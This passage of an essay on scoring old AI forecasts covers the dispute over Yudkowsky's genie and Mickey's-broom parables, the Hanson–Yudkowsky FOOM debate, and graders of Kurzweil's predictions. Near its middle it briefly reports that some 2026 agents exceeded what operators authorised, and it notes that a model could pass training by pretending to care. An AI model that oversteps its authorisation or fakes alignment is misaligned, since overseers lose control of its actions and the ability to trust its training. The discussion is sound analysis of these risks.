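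Yudkowsky's own objection was that nobody can connect an abstract function to an AI. Something physical has to do the rating, such as a model or a person pressing a button, and a clever enough machine might take control of it instead of earning good ratings. Barnett was more optimistic that people could keep supervision secure. Their disagreement was now about AI rather than what anyone wrote in 2007. Barnett had said explicitly that he didn't dispute the parable's narrow point.

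Yudkowsky distinguished beliefs from preferences years before GPT-4, so he didn't invent the distinction afterwards to protect himself. Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that an agent's preferences contain information that its model of the world doesn't. Either side can quote this short piece, because he also wrote there that the problem of building machines that want good outcomes is "extremely unsolved", and that we get what we programmed but not necessarily what we wanted.

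Yudkowsky also described an AI that learns values from examples of smiling people. At first it makes people smile and seems to work well, but once it is clever enough, it covers the universe with microscopic smiley faces. MIRI was therefore considering learned values as well as rules that programmers write by hand. Because Yudkowsky expected good behaviour from a fairly weak system, a scorer can't treat such behaviour as refuting the passage. He doesn't earn much credit for it either, since people who thought alignment was easy also expected it.

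### Was the broom only a toy problem?

Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example, gave a different defence of it in the debate over Barnett's essay. He said that the broom illustrated a gap in theory, because nobody could write down a simple mathematical description of an optimiser that would do something as trivial-sounding as filling a bucket and then stop without large side effects. MIRI hoped that someone would find this annoying enough to solve it, and used a children's cartoon to show that it was a toy problem. He added that older, hand-programmed kinds of AI could already fill buckets in 2016, and that MIRI would probably have used the same example even if general deep learning systems could have done it too.

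MIRI's talks from the period support him. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to move one strawberry safely onto a plate. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) included "simple tasks" among the things that were hard to point a machine at. Soares wrote in a footnote to the Google talk that even with an unlimited computer he couldn't build a smarter-than-human AI that would place the strawberry safely, or one that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The diamond example is more telling because diamond has nothing to do with human morality. If Soares couldn't aim a machine at diamond, the complexity of human values can't have been his only problem.

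Soares also meant the toy problem as a warning. Besides saying that the mathematics was missing, he called the broom "pretty realistic" and explained why a "generally intelligent system" running Mickey's program would go to extremes. Asked in a Nautilus interview how AI could harm people, he again offered the broom as a much better illustration than the Terminator films. One of Bensinger's opponents recalled people at MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to get a general AI to do simple everyday tasks without it wanting to take over the world. This opponent considered GPT-4 roughly a general AI, and so thought it counted against MIRI's theory.

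Bensinger answered that Soares had qualified his claims carefully, for instance by limiting them to systems "sufficiently good at modeling their environment". In the transcript, this phrase appears in the later passage about the broom resisting shutdown. When Soares discusses the flooding, his conditions are that the system is generally intelligent and *executing Mickey's program*. The second condition defends his claim better than the phrase Bensinger chose, because GPT-4 doesn't run anything like Mickey's program.

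### What people understood at the time

Early commenters on the 2007 essay applied it to AI straight away. One wrote that the lessons about genies were of course "supposed to be applied to artificial intelligences". When another suggested a genie that never hurts anyone, someone challenged them to define "hurt" in a real programming language. The thread ran for years, so not every comment dates from 2007. Yudkowsky's note is therefore accurate about the example but a poor guide to how people used the essay. He partly concedes this when he mentions the larger argument.

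The comments are less clear about the difference between a genie knowing your values and wanting to act on them. Yudkowsky had written that a safe genie must *share* your values, which is a claim about what it wants. But one commenter thought the task was to get the genie to know your judgements, either by explaining how you would feel about every possible circumstance or by programming it to work this out, and that both were probably harder than they sounded. So at least one reader thought the difficulty lay in giving the genie knowledge of your values, which is where Yudkowsky now says nobody should have looked for it.

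By 2013 the position was much clearer. Commenters on Bensinger's essay argued over whether future software would be superhumanly good at understanding what people mean but "catastrophically worse" than older software at doing what they mean. A defender of MIRI agreed that a superintelligence could certainly work out what you wanted, and also what your cat or Genghis Khan would want, but wrote that nobody had given a reason for it to care about your wishes over theirs. After this exchange, no informed reader could have thought MIRI expected superintelligences to be confused about human wishes.

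Critics in the same thread pointed out that each generation of software had been better than the last at doing what people meant. Another defender said that extrapolating from that trend was misleading, and that no realistic series of updates to Google Maps would produce a program that wanted to do what its users meant. The trend continued over the next ten years, and the critics' forecast did better than the defender would have expected, though there was no superintelligence on which to test either view.

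In the 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, the organisation's researchers made Yudkowsky's distinction, writing that it is not enough to build a system clever enough to work out the intended goals, because people must also build it to pursue them. They also made Barnett's point that putting the operators' full intentions into machine-readable form was "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". They suggested that a program might instead learn human values from examples, just as a program can learn to identify cats in pictures although nobody can write a rule for doing so. MIRI therefore thought that specifying values by hand was hopeless, but that learning them was an unsolved research problem.

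The earliest sign of when MIRI expected machines to understand language is from 2010, when Yudkowsky replied that it was "well said" that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Barnett guesses that MIRI's people expected machines to understand language only shortly before they surpassed humans in general capability, too late for that understanding to help. Bensinger has since agreed that he and Yudkowsky didn't foresee such good language ability so early.

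GPT-4 counts most clearly against the old texts on this point. Bensinger's 2013 argument depended on a seed AI being too simple to understand what its programmers meant. In 2024, a commenter replying to Yudkowsky described the old paradox that an AI has to understand values before it can care about them, but may already be lethal by the time it understands them. Understanding came before lethal capability, so developers can now try to train systems to act on that understanding. They may not succeed, because a machine could pass the training by pretending to care, as the same commenter pointed out.

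### Reviewers who reject the authors' account

About a year after Barnett's essay, people on LessWrong, the site where most of this debate took place, reviewed it. Seth Herd called it extremely important but "not well executed", and thought its confrontational tone had probably kept the discussion from making progress. Barnett agreed he had been careless with his wording, but said he hadn't changed his mind about the content.

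Another reviewer defended Barnett's history and said that *everyone* had changed their minds, not only MIRI. According to this reviewer, "we" thought in 2007 that it was impossible to extract even approximate human values safely and in a convenient form, and that a superintelligence could do it but would kill everyone. The reviewer said that by 2023 a language model had done it without killing anyone. The reviewer also called Yudkowsky's note an implausible denial that the essay was a parable about AI.

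A comment posted with this review went further. Its writer argued that someone who reads the old essays in 2024 knows what they say better than someone who read them in 2008 and is relying on memory, even if that person wrote them. The writer also complained that the authors' account makes the young Yudkowsky look like a bad writer with bad readers. This is a fair warning against trusting memory over the page. But the reviewer's statement of what "we" thought in 2007 is a memory too, and someone who comes to the essay fresh in 2024 already knows about GPT-4. (How much weight an author's own later testimony deserves is a separate question.)

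In 2023, Barnett was writing about what people at MIRI thought. His own review restates his main idea as a claim about a common belief "around 2015", particularly on LessWrong, that an AI given a goal would follow it rigidly to a disastrous extreme. This could happen even with an instruction in plain English, such as to make as many paperclips as possible. Language models usually don't behave like this. The restated claim is easier to support because it concerns the general mood of a community, but evidence for it doesn't show what Yudkowsky or Soares had claimed.

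### Words from a later debate

People on both sides have tried to settle the matter with the terms *outer alignment* and *inner alignment*, which researchers coined in 2019 to discuss machine learning. Outer alignment means that the objective developers train a system on matches what they want. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective rather than another goal it picked up in training.

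Barnett summarizes MIRI's members as saying that they always thought inner alignment was the hard part. This fits poorly with Bensinger's 2013 essay, in which the genie pursues exactly the function its programmers gave it, but they gave it the wrong one. As Barnett points out, the genie "doesn't care" about what the programmers *intended*. The essay counts against defending MIRI on the grounds that it only ever worried about inner alignment.

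Barnett avoided the term "outer alignment" in his 2023 essay, but in 2024 he wrote that the Outcome Pump story clearly portrays an outer alignment problem. Yudkowsky objected that the term was coined years after the story and that he had never divided the subject that way. Barnett answered that he was using it only as a description. A later word can correctly describe an earlier idea, but using one risks what Skinner called prolepsis. Here, "outer alignment" suggests that writing a good objective is one half of the job and can be finished separately, which Yudkowsky had never agreed to.

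A scorer can describe the dispute better in the vocabulary of the time than in terms from 2019. The abstract of a 2015 conference talk, *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, lists three "formidable challenges": specifying goals that are in fact beneficial, creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and ensuring that it lets people correct mistakes. Soares made a similar distinction between the first two in his talk. So people at the time already separated specifying a goal from getting a machine to pursue it.

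### Two passages under three readings

The table applies the three readings to the most quoted sentence of the 2007 essay and to Soares's remark about the broom.

| Passage | Reading | Claim | Verdict in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" (2007) | Literal | A powerful genie that doesn't share your values will make any shorter wish unsafe | No forecast |
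| | Charitable | A superintelligence is safe only if a large amount of information about human values shapes its preferences | Plausible, and GPT-4 is no evidence against it |
| | Contextual | Nobody can make a powerful AI safe by writing out what people want, and getting human values into it will be hard | Right about writing them out; too gloomy about getting them into a usable form; otherwise open |
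| The broom is "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go (2017) | Literal | The broom is closer to real AI than most fiction is | Too vague to score |
| | Charitable | Nobody knows how to describe mathematically a powerful optimiser that does one small task and stops | A fair report of the state of research in 2017; GPT-4 is irrelevant |
| | Contextual | A very capable AI with a modest task may well do serious harm, because its objective leaves out things people care about | A poor guide to GPT-4; open for smarter-than-human AI |

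The charitable readings are close to what Yudkowsky and Bensinger now say they meant. Both readings are reasonable and have support in the texts, but neither alone would have given the public much reason to worry. Human values can be complicated and still be easy to teach, and a missing piece of mathematics may not matter if engineers find another way. A defender who accepts these readings can't also count the passages as successful warnings.

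The contextual readings rest on different amounts of evidence. The comments on the 2007 sentence, Bensinger's follow-up and MIRI's later papers make it very likely that informed readers took the sentence to be about AI. It is less certain how much difficulty they thought Yudkowsky was claiming. For the broom, the best evidence is the talk itself, which Soares gave to people at Google who hadn't necessarily read anything else by MIRI. They would have heard a warning, though one about machines much more capable than those of 2017. At least one other speaker took the story as a warning about real machines. In *1hr talk intro to AGI safety*, he uses the same film to explain that machines will do exactly what we tell them, which won't be what we want.

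### From GPT-4 to the agents of 2026

In 2023 the evidence people had was GPT-4, which mostly answered questions. A sceptic could fairly say that describing a good outcome is much easier than bringing one about. By 2026 developers were giving language models long tasks to carry out with software tools, and the models usually did what people meant, even when the instructions left a lot out. This is stronger evidence for Barnett's view than he had when he wrote. However, some agents have reportedly gone beyond what their operators authorised while working on a task.

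None of this matters under the literal readings, because nobody has built an Outcome Pump and these agents don't run Mickey's program. It matters very little under the charitable readings, because whether an agent is helpful or oversteps doesn't show whether human values are simple or complicated.

Under the contextual readings both kinds of evidence count, but a scorer has to look at why an agent overstepped. Barnett's essay usefully distinguishes between an agent that fails because your instructions didn't capture what you wanted and one that doesn't follow instructions that did. If nobody told an agent to stay out of a system, and it went in because that helped it finish the job, it behaved much like the broom. If its operators had clearly told it to stay out and it understood them, their instructions weren't the problem, and the case is better evidence of how hard it is to get a machine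 to care.

Even then, the broom may be relevant in another way. The closest thing in a modern agent to Mickey's scoring function is the score that developers used in training, not the user's request in ordinary English. If the developers rewarded an agent for finishing tasks and didn't penalize it for ignoring limits, they made Mickey's mistake, however carefully the user worded the request. To count such a case in Soares's favor, a scorer would need to know how the agent was trained, and reports of these incidents don't always include that.

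## Who did better in the 2008 debate on a sudden intelligence explosion?

The essay on wishes is hard to score partly because there is no rival text to compare it with. Yudkowsky's claims about how suddenly AI would become powerful are easier in this respect, because the economist Robin Hanson answered them point by point. The two argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with a live debate from 2011 and some later papers.

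### What they disagreed about

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to an amazed audience. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made his team radically better at making tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community, and asked why a small team of AIs should be any different.

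Yudkowsky thought AI was different because it could improve itself, and each improvement could make it better at making the next. He expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called FOOM. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else, and could soon develop technology that would take humans decades, probably including machines that build things atom by atom. He often pictured a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement".

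Hanson also expected explosive growth once machines could think as well as people, but he expected the whole economy to share in it. FOOM hasn't happened, but neither man gave a firm date, so that doesn't refute the forecast. A scorer therefore has to look at the smaller claims each man made.

### A score from one document

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the LessWrong writer 1a3orn, does this. To avoid picking only good or bad predictions, 1a3orn used a single document, the debate book of about 700 pages, and mostly kept to claims that its authors made more than once. 1a3orn included only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived by 2023, and admits to skimming sections that seemed irrelevant, such as those on the origin of life. 1a3orn considered the first five claims below relatively easy to judge.

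| Claim, worded so that Yudkowsky says yes and Hanson no | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky right |
| AI will come before emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky ahead, by a little |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson right |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson right |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson right |
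| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Unclear, perhaps slightly for Hanson |
| Simple architectures will generalise very well | Yudkowsky probably never said it |

Cyc is a huge database of facts that people enter by hand in a logical notation. Hanson admired it, but Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge. Language models now do nearly everything better than Cyc without using it. On brain emulation, Yudkowsky gets only a little credit because both men gave very wide ranges for when emulation or AI would arrive.

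The two claims about sharing bear on whether one AI could get far ahead of the others. In 2008 every project had its own design, and Yudkowsky expected this to stop AIs from trading knowledge or improvements. He thought even two AIs of the same design would, in effect, store their thoughts in different languages. Hanson predicted that designs would converge, as they usually do when a technology matures. They have converged since then. Most leading systems now use the same design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text.

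1a3orn treats computing power as perhaps the central trend of the period. Yudkowsky guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. Hanson said that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously. The modern boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose makers ran it on graphics chips so that it could be much larger. For the rest of that decade, the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months.

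Who was right about how much AI would rely on human knowledge depends on which AI one looks at. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side. But GPT-4 learned from a sizeable fraction of everything people have written. 1a3orn gives Hanson a slight lead if language models matter more than Go programs for the future of general AI, but is uncertain whether they do.

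Overall, 1a3orn thinks Hanson "probably does a little better", but accepts that someone who weighted the topics differently might call it a draw or a large win for Hanson.

### Measuring surprise

For each claim, 1a3orn asks who would have been more surprised by what happened, someone who believed Hanson in 2008 or someone who believed Yudkowsky. This makes it possible to score people who gave no probabilities and avoids endless arguments about whether a claim is strictly false. Cyc, for example, still has customers and could in theory succeed one day, but a believer in Cyc would have found the last fifteen years very surprising.

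The rule amounts to a *likelihood ratio*. If *E* is what happened, the ratio in Hanson's favour is

P(*E* | Hanson's view) ÷ P(*E* | Yudkowsky's view)

where each P is the probability that a believer in that view would have given *E* beforehand. A reader then multiplies their starting odds by this ratio, as in the earlier calculation about Vinge's deadline.

Let *E* be the fact that the best AI systems of 2023 needed vastly more computing power than anyone used in 2008. Suppose, using invented numbers, a believer in Hanson's view would have given *E* a 60% chance, and a believer in Yudkowsky's view 15%. The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so a reader who began with even odds should now favour Hanson's view by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

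If Yudkowsky's believer was 95% sure that the best systems would use nothing from Cyc, and Hanson's believer was 50% sure, then Cyc favours Yudkowsky by 1.9 to 1. Including it cuts Hanson's lead to about 2.1 to 1, or 68%. The two topics would cancel out only if Hanson's believer had given Cyc's irrelevance a chance of about 24%. That seems too low, because Hanson had also written that other architectures might well work better.

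But Hanson's praise of Cyc was conditional. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as its creator thought. Knowing a lot did turn out to be very important, yet serious projects ignored Cyc. Hanson correctly predicted that AI would need a great deal of human knowledge, but he was wrong about the form it would take.

The two claims about sharing both favor Hanson for much the same reason, which is that the field settled on one design. They aren't independent evidence, so counting them as two full wins would overstate how well he did.

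### The claim that the scorer couldn't find

Nobody in 2008 wrote down the probabilities that the surprise rule requires, so the scorer has to estimate them by interpreting the text. The last row of the table shows how much the score can depend on that interpretation.

In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can still design cars. He took this as a hint that one general mechanism can handle many subjects. GPT-3, the forerunner of GPT-4, generalised more widely, and with a simpler architecture, than even he had argued for. Yudkowsky would deserve credit if he had predicted this and Hanson had denied it.

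1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and didn't find the argument. A word search can miss a paraphrase. The book also prints the authors' comments but only links to the full threads, so Yudkowsky may have made the argument elsewhere. The nearest passage 1a3orn found says that an AI able to do biology research about as well as a human could also learn many other jobs. That implies the AI would be broad, but a broad system can be simple or complicated.

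Yudkowsky did say repeatedly that only a few deep insights, "about ten" or perhaps just one or two, separated AI from human level. Readers can take this in two ways:

- It could be a claim about how progress happens. Then the evidence favours Hanson, because AI seems to have advanced through many small refinements. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.
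- It could imply that the finished system would be simple. Then the evidence favours Yudkowsky, because GPT-3 is mostly one large transformer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first reading gives a ratio of 3 to 1 for Hanson and the second gives 3 to 1 for Yudkowsky. The first reading would then raise Hanson's view from the 68% in the example above to 86%, and the second would lower it to 41%, so the choice of reading decides who wins. 1a3orn thinks the text supports the first reading better, though its general mood suits the second, and gives the point to neither man.

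### Objections to the score

One commenter, who had only skimmed 1a3orn's post, thought 1a3orn had misread Hanson in it. On this commenter's reading, Hanson believed that intelligence needs a lot of custom engineering for each skill, so he would have expected deep learning to fail. Hanson's "content" would then mean hand-coded knowledge like Cyc's, and the success of networks that simply absorb text would count against him.

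Hanson's praise of Cyc gives this some support. But in 2011 he also cited the success of "massive data" over elegant theories, and wrote that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast mental content and computing resources. He doesn't seem to have foreseen deep learning, but someone who had read those lines would have been less surprised by it than someone who expected a brain in a basement.

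Other commenters disputed verdicts that 1a3orn had called easy. Several would have given Yudkowsky the claim about exchanging knowledge, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch, and merging two networks usually works only if they began their training together. Others answered that people had joined language models to image models, and that hobbyists trained small models on GPT-4's output. Yudkowsky wrote about AIs trading knowledge with each other, and 1a3orn concedes that no AI of 2023 was independent enough to do that, but gives Hanson the point because *people* move knowledge between AI systems. This isn't a literal reading, but it is a fair contextual one, since the original question was whether one project could pull away from the rest.

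One commenter imagined sending either modern chips or today's research papers back to 2008. The commenter thought that the chips alone might have helped researchers discover modern methods eventually, but that the papers would have taken them further, even on old hardware. That may be true, and it would show that good algorithms are valuable, but Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that huge amounts of computing power weren't necessary. Another commenter pointed out that a laptop can run an already trained language model. 1a3orn replied that such models were much less capable than GPT-4 and couldn't keep learning.

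A reviewer of the post drew the harsher lesson that if people still seriously disagree about how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time". The reviewer distinguished forecasters, who are skilled at predicting, from astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions.

This suspicion is useful and fits the claim about a few insights very well. It is too strong as a general rule, because some disputes, like the one over Vinge's deadline, come mostly from careless reading.

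### Which texts make up a record?

1a3orn graded one book. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, is about the man. Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel wanted to persuade people not to give his estimate more weight than those of others who had studied the subject. He listed examples that he himself called "cherry-picked". They include:

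- In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and thought that it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In the 2008 debate he was confident that AI progress would be sudden and local and would need little computing power.
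- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps.

Garfinkel regards the first two as clear misses and the others as disputable. The main text of his summary also makes Yudkowsky's forecast sound more extreme than it was. He writes that Yudkowsky found it at least plausible that economic output could rise by twenty *orders of magnitude* (a factor of ten, twenty times over) in little more than a week, once an AI had nanotechnology. But in the exchange quoted in the footnote, Hanson brought up the figure, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end. Yudkowsky expected "some number of years" of work to bring an AI to a critical point, and explosive growth only after that. This is still an extreme forecast, as Garfinkel says.

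A list of misses can show that someone makes overconfident predictions, but not how often. A critic could list six failures for a forecaster who got 54 out of 60 predictions right, or for one who got only 6 right. Garfinkel partly accepts this. After reading many old documents, he thought that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. When he realised he couldn't show his examples were representative, he dropped that claim from the post and added warnings. He later wrote that he should have explained how he chose the examples.

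When Garfinkel repeated the phrase "at each stage of his career" in his later reflections, one reply objected that his two clearest examples both come from the same very early stage. Ngo objected more broadly, granting that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but arguing that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims, and that for someone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker and giving reliable probabilities are different things. He is right, and his post is about probabilities. But Ngo's point still matters when comparing records, because people can avoid a bad record by making no forecasts.

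People also disagreed about whether the early work should count. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, and one reader compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high school essay. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then start an organisation to prevent it. He added that the old forecast closely resembles the current one. A defender credited Yudkowsky for acting on his belief, since plenty of young people hold strange views just as confidently and do nothing about them.

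Whether to count Yudkowsky's 1999 essay depends on what the record is for. Someone scoring the 2008 debate should leave it out, just as a historian shouldn't read Locke's early politics into his later books. The essay can be included when deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky's probabilities today, but it should get less weight than what he wrote as an adult with more experience. His disavowal of the essay reduces that weight further, though by less than it seems. According to Garfinkel, when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mainly explains why he took so long to see the danger of misaligned AI and says little about his failed predictions of dates.

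### AI that works on AI

When 1a3orn wrote in 2023, there was little evidence on the debate's central question, which was what happens when AI improves AI. By late 2026 there was much more.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a gradual change at the company, from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing and editing whole files. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says such figures probably overstate the gain.

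Producing code is not the same as making progress. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an outside estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the most useful evidence.

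Other findings are less impressive. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test that gave agents six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. They read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents were bad at recognising dead ends, and neither spent half of its budget. Two papers are a very small sample, but *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also finds that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

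*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI systems make progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power. It distinguishes this from full automation of AI research, which some people have treated as sufficient for such an acceleration. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's nine authors explain that they wanted to know whether to expect AI's already rapid progress to speed up.

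Fully automating AI research might not be enough to cause a sudden intelligence explosion, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI does all the research, and a 10% improvement in its algorithms makes it clever enough to find a further 12% in the next six months. The improvement after that is 14.4%, and progress keeps accelerating. If the first 10% leads only to another 8%, the next gain is 6.4%, and the gains keep shrinking unless somebody adds more chips.

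People are now adding chips very quickly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, citing Epoch AI, says the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. A faster year at Anthropic therefore doesn't show a self-sustaining loop. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveys the research and finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making them, but that nobody has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

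This affects four of the verdicts. It doesn't change those on Cyc or brain emulation, and it can't settle what Yudkowsky said about simple architectures.

The growth in computing power from chips strengthens Hanson's case. METR's estimate gives Yudkowsky some support, since a believer in his view would have expected AI to become an important cause of AI progress. But progress at twice the old speed is far short of FOOM, where twenty years of progress in four weeks would be about 260 times the old speed. Yudkowsky had allowed for years of work before the critical point, so a slow start doesn't refute him. A believer in his view would be surprised, though, that the work is going on in some of the world's most valuable companies, with enormous amounts of hardware.

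The question about human knowledge that 1a3orn left open now looks likelier to be resolved in Hanson's favor, because the systems doing AI research are language models that learned from human writing. This could still change, since Wen also mentions training data that models generate themselves, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

Some AI agents run hundreds of experiments but can't tell which line of research is worth a week of computing. That fits Hanson's picture of many small improvements better than Yudkowsky's picture of a few deep insights.

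Anthropic's reported reason for redacting METR's evidence was that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. That only makes sense if an improvement in one project can help another, as Hanson said. But in 2008 Hanson also listed information leaks among the things that stop a leader from getting too far ahead, and a company that keeps its best techniques secret, as he imagined UberTool doing, is trying to prevent those leaks. The 2023 verdict that improvements can spread still stands, but whether they will spread now depends partly on how well companies keep secrets. We can't learn that from the surprise rule or from a closer reading of the debate.

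## How much does the choice of reading change the score?

1a3orn scored the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate alone, and the people who disputed the verdicts didn't rescore the whole list. Ray Kurzweil's predictions allow a better comparison because several people have graded them, sometimes from the same list. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Estimates of how often he has been right range from 7% to 94%, and only part of that gap comes from how graders read his predictions.

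### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

Stuart Armstrong first judged ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, chosen at random. He rated five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He didn't want to rely on one person's opinion, so he recruited volunteers and published their results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013).

He split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. Of the eighteen people who offered to help, nine did. They made 531 assessments in total, each using one of five grades: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

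In a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong printed his instructions to the assessors, which mostly called for a contextual reading. If Kurzweil wrote that people would "routinely" do something, the assessors had to consider how someone in 1999 would have pictured that. They also could not give him the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems in hindsight to describe the attacks of 11 September 2001 but would fit the decline of two institutions just as well. He was more generous about dates, accepting anything that had come true by 2011, and he told assessors not to mark down trivial predictions.

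The volunteers graded 27% of Kurzweil's predictions true and 15% weakly true, so he was more or less right 42% of the time. They graded 14% weakly false and 32% false, and couldn't decide on 11%.

A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded almost the same list and found only 30% true or weakly true. Armstrong gave them the same advice about ambiguity, but they could choose which statements to grade. He also didn't tell them to ignore neighbouring statements, so some may have marked a sentence false because the one before it had failed. Two groups working from nearly the same rules can evidently differ by 12 points.

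### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four people made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements, grading about 24% true or weakly true and about half plainly false.

Predicting twenty years ahead is harder than predicting ten, but Armstrong had also changed the rules. He now told assessors to go by their own intuitive sense of ambiguous words, instead of imagining a reader in 1999, and he no longer allowed two extra years. The allowance could have mattered. One reader noticed that two predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, seemed to have gone from false in 2019 to true in 2020 because of the pandemic. (Another thought that remote teaching still shouldn't count, since Kurzweil had been describing normal life and not an emergency.)

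With so many assessors, Armstrong could measure how much they disagreed. He numbered the grades from 1 to 5 and calculated the standard deviation for each statement. It is 0 if everyone agrees, about 1.4 if the assessors use all five grades equally, and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". The standard deviation averaged 0.97, so a typical assessor was roughly one grade away from the others' average.

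The assessors agreed perfectly on only five statements, most of them about virtual reality, and graded all five false. They disagreed most about a statement that computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". Its grades had a standard deviation of 1.7, which means many assessors chose opposite ends of the scale. People who know the same facts about students and laptops can still disagree about what counts as "rarely".

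Many assessors couldn't decide how to score Kurzweil's statement that it was "now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions. One reader objected that this was obvious long before 1999. But in the book, Kurzweil writes as if from 2019, and the sentence leads up to a claim that engineers have used what they learned about the brain to design neural networks. The sentence probably wasn't meant as a forecast, but it looked like one once Armstrong had split the passage into separate statements.

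### Does every part have to be right?

Another reader went through the ten Kurzweil predictions that Armstrong had originally scored and gave Kurzweil 10–20%, where Armstrong had given him 50%. The reader explained that Armstrong would call a prediction weakly true if most of it held up, while the reader required every part to be basically right. In one prediction about the economy, the reader thought the first sentence was true, the second probably false and the third certainly false, and so marked the whole prediction false. The reader added that Kurzweil would do better if somebody scored the sentences separately.

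The choice of rule can change a score a lot, even when scorers interpret the text the same way. Suppose each prediction has three parts, and each part independently has a 70% chance of being right. On average, a scorer who grades the parts separately will give the author 70%, one who requires all three to be right will give 34%, and one who requires at least two will give 78%.

Splitting a prediction into separate statements can inflate its score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% even though there were no intelligent roads. The volunteer wondered why the statements counted separately. A second reader replied that "A, though B" asserts both things,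 so each deserves its own grade. That is logically correct, but it lets authors raise their scores by listing things that will stay the same.

The reader who gave 10–20% hadn't looked anything up, and would have marked one prediction false if Armstrong hadn't linked to a newspaper article showing that the technology existed. So even here, a small part of the difference in scores was about facts.

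### What the comparisons can't separate

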